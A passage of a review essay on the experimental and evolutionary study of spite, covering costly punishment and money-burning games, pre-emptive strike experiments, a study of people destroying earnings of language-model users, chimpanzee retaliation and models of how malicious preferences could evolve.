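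The reply also explains why people have a motive, whereas these experiments are best at showing what the motive is. If people get angry at cheats because anger once deterred cheating, they may still want revenge when they punish. Bone and Raihani point out that the experiments can't show which function the motive evolved for. People who pay for fines that don't narrow an income gap could have a psychology that evolved to deter cheats, or equally one that evolved to level incomes in a world where punishment usually harmed the target more than the punisher.

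Another objection is that most of these games give people only two responses to a cheat, paying to fine the cheat or doing nothing. In everyday life they could stop helping the cheat, find another partner, complain to others or ask for compensation. Raihani and Bshary suspect that people punish more in laboratories because they lack these alternatives, and they point to field studies in which people were often unwilling to punish. Francesco Guala therefore separates a "narrow" reading of the experiments from a "wide" one. A game may show that some people will pay to hurt a cheat without showing that they do so in ordinary life.

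The lack of alternatives could distort the measurement of spite as well. Suppose a victim would rather get the stolen money back than see the thief suffer. If the game offers only a fine, this victim may buy one as the closest substitute and look vengeful. Few of the designs above would detect the mistake. An experimenter could test for it by offering the fine and the return of the money at the same price.

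### Six games for the same people

Most of these experiments compare groups of people, so they show which motives are at work but not who has which motive. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) gave six games to each of 2,010 people, in samples representative of the United Kingdom and the United States. In each game, participants decided whether to punish a partner who stole and whether to punish one who didn't. The games varied whether the thief finished ahead, whether a fine could change the gap, whether a computer had chosen the theft, and whether the victim was someone else. Claessens and colleagues predicted in advance the pattern of twelve decisions each motive would produce, then counted the people who matched a pattern exactly.

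| Pattern | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Never punishes | 873 |
| Punishes when it makes everyone's payoffs more equal | 136 |
| Punishes only to avoid having less than the thief | 129 |
| Punishes any deliberate theft, including from others | 24 |
| Punishes only deliberate theft from oneself | 15 |
| Punishes anyone who gained at one's expense, even if a computer chose | 11 |
| Punishes whenever it improves one's relative position | 4 |
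| Punishes only thieves whom the fine would put behind | 2 |
| Punishes only people who did not steal | 0 |

The other 816 people fitted none of the patterns exactly. When Claessens and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for occasional slips, never punishing was still the most common pattern, followed by the egalitarian one.

Competitive punishment looks very rare here, but the test for it was demanding. Participants had to pay in ten of the twelve decisions to be classified as competitive, but in only one to be classified as avoiding a disadvantage. Somebody who wanted to get ahead but passed up a few chances would have been left unclassified. Claessens and colleagues reply that cost can't be the whole explanation, because some expensive patterns, such as punishing everybody in every game, were fairly common.

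This pattern is the most interesting for the study of spite, but it isn't among the nine. A person with a $\beta$ above 1 would pay for all twelve fines, including those that took no more than they cost. The results don't show that malice is rare, because the people most likely to be malicious went into the unclassified group. Those people may instead have been careless or thought that nothing was at stake. About 38% of participants didn't believe that their decisions affected anyone's real earnings.

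Participants' later answers suggest that carelessness partly explains their choices. People who agreed that they had wanted to punish those who did no harm also tended to agree that they had chosen at random (a correlation of 0.58).

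## Do people harm others without provocation or gain?

In a money-burning game, a player can destroy some of another player's earnings, sometimes at a price, and gains nothing by doing so. The players are anonymous, and in many versions each makes a single decision. Nobody has stolen or cheated, so there is nothing to punish, and there is no prize for finishing ahead. Malice is therefore a more plausible explanation for destroying money here than in a game about theft. But players may also do it because they are envious, afraid, bored or confused, or because they think the experimenter wants them to.

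### Burning money at a price

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran an early version with 116 people at Warwick University, in groups of four. Players first built up money by betting. Two of the four, picked by alphabetical order of surname, also received a large gift, and everyone knew about it. These two then held about £11 on average, and the other two about £6. Each player could next destroy anyone else's money at a price of 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound.

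Of these players, 62.5% burned something, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. People burned smaller amounts when the price reached 25 pence, but the share who burned anything didn't depend on the price. If players weigh their own loss against the victim's, as in the earlier formula, they burn money only when $\beta$ is above the price, so fewer people should burn money as the price rises from 0.02 to 0.25. Either hardly anyone had a $\beta$ between those two figures, or players weren't making that calculation.

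Most burners destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of anyone else's. Players without a gift also burned gift money more readily than money won by betting. Both patterns suggest that many burners resented an undeserved advantage, which is a narrower motive than wanting others to lose.

### Hiding who did it

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) removed the gifts and called the result the joy-of-destruction game. Forty students at Tilburg University worked in anonymous pairs that stayed the same throughout. In each round, students were paid to evaluate one, two or three magazine advertisements. The number was random, so both members of a pair could expect the same income. Each could then destroy up to 80 cents of the other's money for free.

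In the open version of the experiment, students could see how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed up to €1.60 of each student's money, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner was responsible. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the difference to fear of retaliation, but shame probably contributes too. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review a later version by Abbink and Herrmann that lasted only one round, in which players paid 1 unit to destroy 5. About 10% did so openly and 25.8% did so when chance could take the blame. These players had no later round to fear, so some of them must have held back because the victim would know. Bauer et al., in *Nastiness in Groups*, found that people are also more destructive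 when they decide as a group, and Jeon and Mago put the increase at roughly 4% to 13%. (The hidden versions also made random losses a normal part of the game, which may have made one more loss seem trivial.)

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) supports these results. It combined 95 studies of several kinds of game and found that people destroyed others' income in about 30% of the cases where they could. The average was 34% in joy-of-destruction games and 23% in money-burning games with unequal incomes. Watson and colleagues suspect that such figures are too high because experiments that find no spite are less likely to reach a journal. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign of this bias, and published studies reported somewhat less destruction than unpublished ones.

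### Free harm in an auction

In the experiment by Kimbrough and Reiss, 48 students bid in 16 auctions in which the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Anyone who lost could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price. Before making their final bids, students learned the highest opening bid. A student who didn't want to win could therefore make the winner pay more, at no cost, by bidding just below it. The winner couldn't tell whether the rival who set the price had bid normally or had raised the bid to do harm.

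In nearly 70% of these decisions, students did either no harm or as much as they could. But of the 45 students who had a chance to do harm, only 6 never did any and only 5 did the maximum every time. The other 34 fell somewhere in between. Most were fairly steady from one auction to the next, but 12 showed a clear trend, and 10 of those did more harm over time.

Harm of this kind, which costs the bidder nothing, isn't psychological spite and may not even be malicious. Karakostas and colleagues left this type of auction out of their analysis because people often bid too much by mistake or in the hope of winning. Kimbrough and Reiss had largely dealt with that problem by telling students which bid they would have to beat. Many students also bid exactly one step below it, whereas careless bids would have been spread over the whole range below. It is harder to rule out that some students thought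 pushing up a rival's price was simply how one plays an auction.

### Harm by players who are ahead

Envy can't explain why someone would harm a person who has less than they do. In Abbink and Sadrieh's game, a student who evaluated three advertisements couldn't have earned less than their partner in that round. In the hidden version, these students still destroyed an average of 12.6 cents, compared with 14.0 cents for students who had evaluated one advertisement and 22.1 cents for those who had evaluated two. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. A student who was ahead in one round could still have been behind over the whole game, so this evidence against envy is only suggestive.

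Karakostas and colleagues found a similar pattern across many kinds of game. Players destroyed income in 18% of cases when they had an unearned advantage over their victims and in 26% when they had an unearned disadvantage. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Jauernig and colleagues in which people competed and then played a joy-of-destruction game. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did.

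Envy therefore seems to account for some of the harm but not all of it. Players who are ahead may harm others to widen their lead, which costs little in almost all of these games, or because they expect the others to attack them. One of Zizzo and Oswald's favoured players wrote that the others were bound to "fry" someone with so much money, "So I fried them first", and added a written laugh. The player seems to have acted out of both self-defence and glee, and the amount burned doesn't measure how much each contributed.

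### Expecting to be a victim

Many people who destroy someone else's money expect others to destroy theirs. In the hidden version of Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56.3% of the players who destroyed money expected this. The rest, about 11% of all players, did not, so they couldn't have acted out of fear of it. Fear may also explain fewer than the 56.3%, because people who want to do harm may assume that others do too.

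A more direct test is to let only one player do harm. According to Jeon and Mago, the share of players who do harm in such experiments ranges from zero to 15.5%. In one experiment with more than 400 Americans, about 11% reduced a stranger's income when they knew nothing about that person, though doing so cost them nothing. Herders in southern Namibia had to pay to do harm, and some did so without expecting to be harmed in return. The rate among these herders was 22% in areas with poor grazing and 7% in areas with better grazing, which may mean that living with scarcity makes people more willing to harm others.

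### Boredom, error and invitation

Players who can only destroy money or do nothing may destroy it out of boredom. *What Drives Destruction?* tested this by giving some players another activity. Destruction fell almost to zero, so boredom apparently can explain it. Destruction also fell almost to zero when the instructions presented the money as jointly owned by the players. According to Jeon and Mago, this was the only experiment in which harm cost the player as much as each victim lost. A wish to get ahead can't explain harm at that price.

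Boredom doesn't explain Abbink and Sadrieh's results well, though. They built their game around a long, tedious task partly to prevent boredom, and students still destroyed money in 39.4% of the hidden decisions.

A player who wants to do something, or to affect a stranger, might be just as happy to help. Watson and colleagues let 346 participants add to a partner's points or take them away for the same price. About 66% helped, 25% did nothing and 8.4% did harm. That rate of harm is lower than in most games that offer no chance to help, but the games also differ in other ways. To find out whether the option to help made the difference, an experimenter would have to offer it to only some players of the same game.

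Some of that 8.4% may have been mistakes. Watson and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had done. Of the 29 who had harmed their partner, 13 didn't answer, 9 correctly said that they had lowered their partner's score, and 7 gave a wrong answer, possibly out of confusion or shame. Error explains less of Zizzo and Oswald's result, because when they excluded everyone who seemed to have misunderstood, 62% of the remaining players had still burned money. Explaining the rules aloud reduced the share of burners among these players from 67% to 58%, but the amount burned went up.

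Zizzo and Oswald had also urged players to practise burning money on the screen before deciding, which may have suggested that burning was the point. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction when an authority encouraged it, although this finding comes from a single study. However, people who want to please an experimenter should do the most harm when they have to report it in person. In a study of 480 people in rural Namibia, Vorlaufer found that the rate of destruction was lowest, at 15.8%, when people had to tell the experimenter what they had chosen. It was 29.8% when the experimenter could find out but they didn't have to say it, and 19.4% when nobody could find out.

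Watson and colleagues also tested whether other players' behaviour could encourage harm. They told some participants that most previous players, or the highest scorer, had harmed their partners. Others were told that these players had helped or had done nothing. All of this information was invented. People who heard about harm were less generous than people who heard about help, by 1.25 points on average on a scale from −10 to 10. But they still tended to help, and it made no difference whether they had heard about the majority or the highest scorer. This suggests that examples of spite can make people less kind, but gives little reason to think that they make many people spiteful.

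### Burning the earnings of people who used AI

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had workers count small pictures in five grids for a bonus of up to £1. Some workers could press a button to see a language model's answer. A separate group of 491 people in the United Kingdom then received 40p each and could spend it to reduce a worker's bonus, with each penny spent destroying five pence of the bonus. They made a decision for every level of language model use, knowing that one decision would count. The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed.

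| Grids done with the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deciders saw the actual use** | 9.7% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| **Deciders saw the worker's own report** | 11.5% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 32.3% |

When a worker had no access to the model, people destroyed an average of 9.8%, and most destroyed nothing. This destruction looks unprovoked. The increase from about 10% to 36% was a response to what the worker had done. It can't be due to envy of the money, because every worker in these decisions had earned the full bonus.

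Whether the extra harm counts as punishment depends on whether using the model was wrong. The experiment openly allowed workers to use it, and nobody lost anything when they did. But many of the people deciding seem to have thought that the worker hadn't earned the money. Those who judged users of the model to be lazier also tended to burn more of the users' earnings (a correlation of 0.43). People burned slightly more from workers who said they had never used the model than from workers who verifiably hadn't, presumably because they suspected some of lying. The increase is therefore better described as third-party punishment for a gain that seemed undeserved than as unprovoked harm, even if the punishers were being unreasonable.

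The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroy more when they have to decide in advance for every possible case, as participants did here. Seeing all the levels of use side by side may also have led participants to think they should treat each level differently.

### The Spitefulness Scale

Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, measured spitefulness with a questionnaire instead of a game. People say how strongly they agree with 17 statements, including one about being willing to take a punch so that someone they dislike will take two. The researchers tested the scale on 946 students and then on a national sample of 297 adults, according to Oakland University's *Research explores spitefulness, an understudied 'dark' personality trait* (2014).

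The scale measures how willing people say they are to harm others, often at some loss or risk to themselves. GBH's *Why are we spiteful even though it bites us back* (2014) reports that high scorers tended to be more aggressive and callous, while people who were conscientious or prone to guilt scored lower. Callousness is also central to psychopathy, which psychologists group with narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) as the "dark triad". Spitefulness overlaps with these traits but doesn't seem to be just a combination of them, since Martínez and Maner found that it predicted costly punishment even after they controlled for all three.

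Ibanez and Saadaoui, in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, found that people were more destructive in an open joy-of-destruction game if they had more Machiavellian traits or expected their partners to be destructive.

A questionnaire can ask people about harms they would accept that no experimenter could impose, such as a punch, and about many situations instead of one. This can help identify people who are generally more willing to do harm. But respondents' answers have no consequences for them, so they can hide or exaggerate their spite. A score also doesn't show how much someone would give up to hurt another person. Marcus told GBH that he doesn't really know what a five-point difference on an aggressiveness scale means, and the same problem applies to spitefulness.

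The answers are even weaker evidence of motive. A person who would take a punch to see an enemy take two might enjoy the enemy's pain, or might be retaliating for an earlier wrong. Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025), in *Spitefulness and envy*, linked spitefulness to malicious envy, the kind that makes people want to bring down someone more fortunate. They suggest the link may be partly due to a self-centred view of fairness, in which people care how others treat them but not how they treat others. Some high scorers may therefore believe they are righting a wrong. To separate them from people who simply want others to suffer, the questionnaire would have to ask whether respondents would still take the punch if the other person had never wronged them.

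## When is harm defensive?

Harm is defensive when the actor does it to stop or prevent an attack that the actor expects. For example, some players burn a stranger's money because they expect the stranger to burn theirs. If A strikes B in the mistaken belief that B is about to attack, the harm is still defensive. The harm is not defensive if A strikes B out of dislike, even if B was planning an attack that A knew nothing about.

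Suppose again that A and B have 10 units each, and A gives up 1 unit to make B lose 3. A might be doing any of four things:

- Stopping an attack under way. B is grabbing 4 of A's units, and the blow makes B let go.
- Striking first. B has done nothing yet, but A thinks B will take the 4 units unless A disables B now.
- Deterring a later attack. B could still take the units after the blow, but now expects to suffer for it.
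- Taking revenge. B robbed A long ago and can't do it again.

An observer who sees only the two losses could take any of these for spite. When A stops an attack, A ends with 9 units instead of 6, but the observer never sees the 6. When A strikes first, there is no attempted theft to see. Deterrence benefits A in later meetings, which the observer may not see. If B had already cheated A, deterrence is also punishment in the biologists' sense, but A can also deter someone who has only made threats. Revenge doesn't protect A from anything, so it isn't defensive, although it may look that way.

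One way to separate defence from spite is to make B harmless before A decides. A then has no attack to stop or prevent, so A should keep the 1 unit unless A wants to warn other people, but someone who wants B to lose should still pay.

### The pre-emptive strike game

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, compared two versions of a game played by anonymous pairs. In the first, each player had 1,500 yen and 60 seconds in which they could press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer strike back. If neither pressed, both kept everything. According to Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, half of the players in this version pressed. In the second version, only one player in each pair had a working button, and 1 of those 26 players pressed it.

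In both conditions, destroying 1,000 yen cost 100 yen, which is worthwhile for anyone with a $\beta$ above 0.1 in the earlier formula for spite, whether or not the partner can strike. Ill will, a wish to finish ahead, boredom and error should therefore produce about the same number of attacks in both conditions, while fear of the partner should produce attacks only when the partner has a button. The difference of about 46 percentage points thus measures fear. The remaining 4% could come from spite or from any of the other causes.

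The subtraction may overstate how much of the harm is defensive. With only 26 people, the true rate of attack on a harmless partner could be as high as about 20%. The subtraction also assumes that giving the partner a button only adds fear. A player who would enjoy hurting the partner might be ashamed to attack someone defenceless, and might welcome the excuse that the partner was dangerous. Some of the 46 points would then be due to spite.

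Fear can be quite reasonable in this game. Suppose A and B are equally fast, and A thinks B will press with probability $p$. If B wasn't going to press, A wastes 100 yen by pressing. If B was, A gains an even chance of ending with 1,400 yen instead of 500, which is worth 450 on average. Pressing therefore pays when

$$-100(1-p) + 450p > 0$$

or when $p$ is above about 18%. Half of the players did press, so a player who cared only about money would have been right to do the same. Yet if everyone cared only about money, and knew that everyone else did, nobody would have a reason to start. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* makes a similar point: people attack because they fear that their partner may be competitive. A few spiteful players, or a mere suspicion that there are some, can thus cause many attacks by people who wish nobody any harm.

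Mifune and colleagues ran the game again with 176 students, who started with 1,000 yen and lost only 500 if their partner struck first. By the same reasoning, pressing in this version pays only if $p$ is above a third. Only 19.3% pressed, so waiting paid better on average, and those who pressed out of fear had overestimated the danger. The students who pressed did report worrying more about their partner than the others had (5.5 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale). The students also belonged to groups based on which of two painters they preferred, and they attacked members of their own group exactly as often as outsiders.

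Afterwards the students said how satisfied they would be with a successful attack and with both players holding back. Of the 34 who had pressed, 17 preferred that both hold back, 12 were equally satisfied with either and 5 preferred the attack. Mifune and colleagues conclude that only those five acted out of spite, but the true number may be higher. The 12 were as satisfied with 900 yen after an attack as with 1,000 yen after both held back, so either 100 yen meant little to them or something made up for it, possibly the partner's loss.

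### A button that only disarms

The remainder was much larger in a Chinese study. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, gave 140 students 150 coins each and let them pay 10 to press a button that made a partner lose 100. When the partner could press too, 56.5% attacked, but 32.4% attacked even when the partner couldn't. Some of those who attacked a harmless partner may have been confused. The instructions described pressing the button as a way to protect one's coins, and students facing a harmless partner still rated their worry that the partner would press at 1.9 out of 10.

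Liu and colleagues then offered players a second choice besides the red button, a blue button that cost each player 10 coins and ruled out any further attack. Simunovic and colleagues had also used this option.

| | Partner could strike | Partner could not strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressed red (partner loses 100)** | 13.0% | 16.9% |
| **Pressed blue (partner loses 10)** | 46.4% | 11.3% |
| **Waited** | 40.6% | 71.8% |

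This is a better test of spite than the remainder, because both buttons cost the same and give the same protection, and red adds only 90 coins of damage. Most people who wanted safety pressed blue, and about as many pressed red when they had something to fear as when they didn't. So perhaps 15% wanted the extra damage, though this group would include players who wanted to finish ahead and players who still didn't understand the rules.

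*War or Peace?* describes similar behaviour among Americans, Chinese and Japanese. In each country, more than half of the people who had pressed red switched to blue once they could. Only 15% of the Chinese participants stuck to red against a Japanese partner, and 24% of the Japanese did so against a Chinese partner. Both groups were more likely to switch when they faced an American, so hostility between particular countries seems to have played some part.

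Fear doesn't explain every pattern in these games. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that attacks were most common when a group of three faced a lone individual. They had expected people to attack more when they faced a group of three than when they faced one person.

### Attackers and defenders

Everyone in the two-button version of the pre-emptive strike game has the same choices, so the experimenter must infer who is afraid and who is aggressive. *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues) instead assigned people to attack or defend. Three attackers and three defenders each received 20 experimental euros and chose how much to put into their side's pool, knowing that this money would be lost. If the attackers' pool was larger, they shared whatever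 the defenders had left. Otherwise, everyone kept what they hadn't spent.

Across 46 of these contests, with 276 people, attackers spent about 7.7 euros each per round and defenders about 10.6. In equilibrium, attackers would have spent 10.2 and defenders 9.8, almost the same amount. Attackers won 22.5% of the rounds, less than the predicted 32%.

Attackers also coordinated less well. Their contributions varied more within a group, and in one experiment 23% of them contributed nothing. When teammates could fine each other, that share fell to 13%, but the attackers won no more often. In another experiment, having teammates choose in turn and see earlier contributions raised the attackers' success rate from 20% to 35%. De Dreu and colleagues therefore attribute the attackers' failures to poor coordination more than to unwillingness to fight.

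Coordination can't fully explain the difference between attackers and defenders, because a lone attacker has nobody to coordinate with. *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (De Dreu and Gross, 2019) reports two-person contests between 85 attackers and 85 defenders. Attackers again spent less than defenders, mainly because they more often spent nothing, and defenders kept their money in 66.4% of rounds. De Dreu and Gross explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

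The attackers in these contests stood to gain from the harm, so their aim could have been entirely selfish. If some also liked to see the defenders lose everything, they should have spent more than the equilibrium amount, but attackers in the group contests spent less. In similar contests described in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, however, attackers spent more than theory predicts, and more still when their own environment was unpredictable. The defenders' spending blocked an attack without taking anything from the attackers' own funds, so it shows how much people will pay for protection but little about how much harm they would do to get it.

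Defenders can also be wrong about who threatens them, and harm that follows from such a misjudgement would still be defensive. Romano and De Dreu (2026), in *Intentions poorly explain how and why people engage in offensive and defensive forms of violence*, describe contests among people from 51 countries who misjudged how competitive foreigners were. They tended to spend more on defence against the less competitive groups than against the more competitive ones. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people spent more on both attack and defence when their opponent came from their own country.

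### Chimpanzees and the food table

Each chimpanzee sat in a small room with food on a sliding table outside. Those that retaliated against thieves pulled a rope that collapsed the table (Oneindia, 2007). Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* and Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* give the approximate rates.

| What happened to the food | How often the chimpanzee collapsed the table |
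|---|---|
| It was eating the food itself | Almost never |
| The food was out of reach | About 30% |
| Another chimpanzee was eating the food, but had not stolen it | About 30% |
| Another chimpanzee had pulled the food away | 50% |

The chimpanzees collapsed the table about 30% of the time when another chimpanzee got the food without stealing it, and about as often when the food was out of reach. This looks like frustration at not eating, and there is no sign that they minded the other animal's good luck. Theft raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. Smithsonian Magazine's *Animal Insight* explains that when there was no theft, a person had moved the food to the other chimpanzee, so that animal had done nothing to get it.

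An earlier study, *What's in it for me?* (2006), tested for spite where no theft had occurred. In three experiments, chimpanzees could pull a rope that brought food closer while moving another piece of food further away. They attended to their own food and showed neither altruism nor spite. According to the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves*, this held even when they knew they could get nothing.

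Smithsonian Magazine plausibly presents the chimpanzees' vengeance as a deterrent, since a thief that loses its meal might hesitate next time, but the rates don't show that thieves stole any less afterwards. A robbed chimpanzee also gave up little by retaliating. It had already lost the food and only had to pull a rope to collapse the table, whereas a chimpanzee that was eating would have lost its own meal. So although the experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees respond to theft, it is weak evidence of what they would give up to hurt a thief.

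Chimpanzees also seem to respond only to theft from themselves. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* describes a later experiment by Riedl in which an uninvolved chimpanzee could make stolen food fall out of a thief's reach. It was no more likely to do so after a theft than after the experimenter had taken the victim's food away.

### Revenge

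Deterrence may explain why people are vengeful. If B knows that A will hit back even when doing so no longer benefits A, B has a reason to leave A alone, so natural selection could favour vengefulness. *Revenge* (Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, 2019) reviews research that finds a broadly similar rationale for behaviour that seems merely destructive. Even so, A may not be thinking about deterrence when taking revenge.

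People who wanted to deter an offender would presumably act soon, and in a way that the offender could connect with the offence. *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations* examined everyday acts of revenge and found that they were about as severe as the original offence, but were usually delayed and tended to concern a different area of life. Suppose B takes credit for A's work, and six months later A quietly leaves B off a guest list. B may never connect the two, and so may not be deterred from taking credit again.

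This evidence is indirect because it concerns the form of revenge, not what offenders did next. A may have waited only until it was safe to act, and friends who hear the story may treat A more carefully even if B never finds out. The evidence is more convincing alongside the experiments in which people paid to fine someone who would never learn of the fine. Many people who take revenge don't seem to be trying to deter anyone.

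Someone who takes revenge doesn't necessarily want the offender to suffer. If B steals from A, A may want the units back, an apology, or to be level with B again, and in each case B's loss is a means to something else. Under the psychological definition, revenge is malice when A wants B's loss as an end. Suppose B returns the stolen units, apologises and moves abroad for good. If A would still secretly give up 1 unit to make B lose 3, A's revenge is psychological spite.

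B's offence explains why A wants B to suffer a loss, but it doesn't make that loss a means to something else. A might object that B deserves to suffer and that wanting justice isn't malice, which is fair in ordinary speech. The offence does affect how far the malice extends. A may have no wish to hurt anyone else, and would then show no spite in a money-burning game with a stranger, so it helps to say whom the malice is directed at.

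A person can act from both fear and malice. Suppose A would give up as much as 3 units to hurt B while B is dangerous, but only 1 once B is harmless and has made amends. Defence and redress would then account for about 2 of the 3 units, and malice for at most the remaining 1.

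## When can a harmful disposition be said to have been selected for?

Suppose B is harmless and has made full amends, and A would still give up 1 unit to hurt B. A's ancestors may have felt this leftover malice too and left more descendants because of it. But a trait can also become common without helping anyone, and a trait that did help may have done so through an effect other than the harm.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

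In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to illustrate the difference between "selection of" and "selection for". Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes the toy as a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom, with balls of several sizes and colours at the top. When someone shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. These happen to be green, but a small red ball would also have fallen through, and a large green one would not. So there was selection of green balls, but selection for small size.

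In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait if individuals who have it are fitter on average than those who don't. There is selection for the trait only if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Suppose the same genes make people quick to anger and also malicious, in that they enjoy seeing offenders suffer. If thieves avoid angry people, and angry people therefore have more children, malice becomes more common along with anger. There would be selection for anger but only selection of malice, because the anger deters thieves and the malice doesn't.

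The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nothing in nature settles which of two linked traits was selected for, since nature has no breeder with a trait in mind. Sober replied that causes settle it. Balls pass through the toy's holes because of the balls' size, even if nobody ever puts in a large green one. This seems right, but it doesn't help a researcher much when two traits rarely occur separately, as with anger and malice.

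Anyone who says that selection favoured a harmful disposition has three things to establish.

- **Heritable variation.** Individuals must differ in how readily they harm others, and their offspring (or their imitators, if the disposition spreads by copying) must tend to resemble them. The Spitefulness Scale finds differences between people, but the scores alone can't show whether children inherit them.
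- **A reproductive effect that runs through the harm.** B's loss, or B's fear of it, must be part of the reason A leaves more descendants. West and colleagues set a similar standard for cooperation. An elephant's dung feeds beetles, but they don't call producing it cooperation, because elephants did not evolve to do it for the beetles' benefit.
- **The setting in which the effect held.** Sober points out that "big animals are fitter than small ones" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the environment, including the other traits in the population. "Selection favours harm" is incomplete in the same way. A's attack on B left A with more young in a group of three and fewer in a group of ten.

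The toy is misleading in that it makes selection look like elimination. In Luque's computer game, each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. No ball dies, yet after seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. A type's success is therefore not evidence that it harmed its rivals.

### How a taste for harm can pay

Economists have modelled the evolution of preferences using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. Players in these models act on their preferences, but their material payoffs, rather than their satisfaction, determine which preferences spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises the early results. Bester and Güth found in 1998 that altruistic preferences can be stable when each player's effort benefits the other. Two years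 later, Bolle and Possajennikov extended the model to explain spiteful preferences when each player's actions hurt the other.

A game of Chicken shows how a preference for harming others could benefit the individual who has it. A and B both want a prize of 4 units, and each can stand firm or give way. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B stands firm | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A stands firm** | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
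| **A gives way** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

A selfish player prefers to stand firm against someone who will give way, and to give way to someone who won't. When two selfish players can't predict each other, in equilibrium each stands firm half the time and earns 1 unit on average.

Suppose A is an ill-wisher who gives B's payoff a weight of $-\beta$, as in the earlier formula. If B stands firm, fighting instead of giving way lowers A's payoff by 2 units and B's by 6. The ratio is again 1:3, so A fights if $\beta$ is above 1/3. A also prefers to stand firm if B gives way. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, A therefore stands firm whatever B does. If B is selfish and knows this, B gives way, and A takes all 4 units without a fight.

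Ill-wishers do worse when they meet each other, because both stand firm and both lose 2. If a share $x$ of the population are ill-wishers and everyone can see who they are, the average payoffs are

$$\text{Ill-wisher: } 4 - 6x \qquad \text{Selfish player: } 1 - x$$

Ill-wishers earn more than selfish individuals until they make up 60% of the population, at which point both types earn the same. Average earnings are then 0.4, compared with 1 when everyone was selfish.

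Malice is selected for in this model, but only because other players give way to it. An ill-wisher that fights loses 2 units and wins nothing. The benefit comes from the harm that others expect, and the fights are a by-product, like the green colour of the balls. Because ill-wishers gain overall while they are spreading, their behaviour counts as selfish in Hamilton's table, even though their motive is malicious.

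The result isn't limited to the game of Chicken. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spiteful preferences were stable under a wide range of conditions when payoffs were quadratic. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, developed a method for predicting which preferences will spread in a wide class of games, and used it to study both overconfidence and concern about others' payoffs.

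A taste for harm can also pay when the harm consists of doing less for a group. In the model by Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, $n$ people put effort into something they all share, and players tend to copy those who earn more. Selection draws a uniform population towards giving each other person's payoff a weight of

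$$\lambda = \frac{g + s - 1}{n(k - g) + g + s - 1}$$

where $g$ is lower the faster the benefits tail off, $k$ is higher the faster the cost of effort mounts, and $s$ is higher the more the members' efforts depend on one another. (Cheikbossian and Peña use Greek letters for these.) The weight is negative when $s$ is below $1-g$. In that case one person's effort can stand in for another's, so when a malevolent member slacks off, the others work harder to make up for it. With $g$ at 0.5, $k$ at 2 and $s$ at 0.1, the weight is about −0.15 in a pair and −0.03 in a group of ten. If efforts are easy enough to substitute, a uniform population doesn't last, and splits into types that care about others to different degrees.

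### When others can't see the malice

In the game of Chicken, B gave way because B knew what A was like. If ill-wishers look like everyone else, B has no reason to treat A differently. Half of all the players B meets will stand firm, and against them standing firm and giving way both earn 1 on average. A always stands firm, so A earns an average of 1, like the other players.

If hidden ill-wishers become more common, selfish players can give way more often, and everyone still earns 1. But once more than half the population are ill-wishers, there are too many fights even if every selfish player gives way, and ill-wishers start to earn less. So hidden ill-wishers can persist in this game, but selection doesn't favour them.

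Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general result of this kind in 2007. If players can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could earn more by acting differently. Some players may still be malicious, but only if they behave in a way that a purely selfish player could also choose. In Possajennikov's games, only selfish preferences are stable when players can't see each other's preferences.

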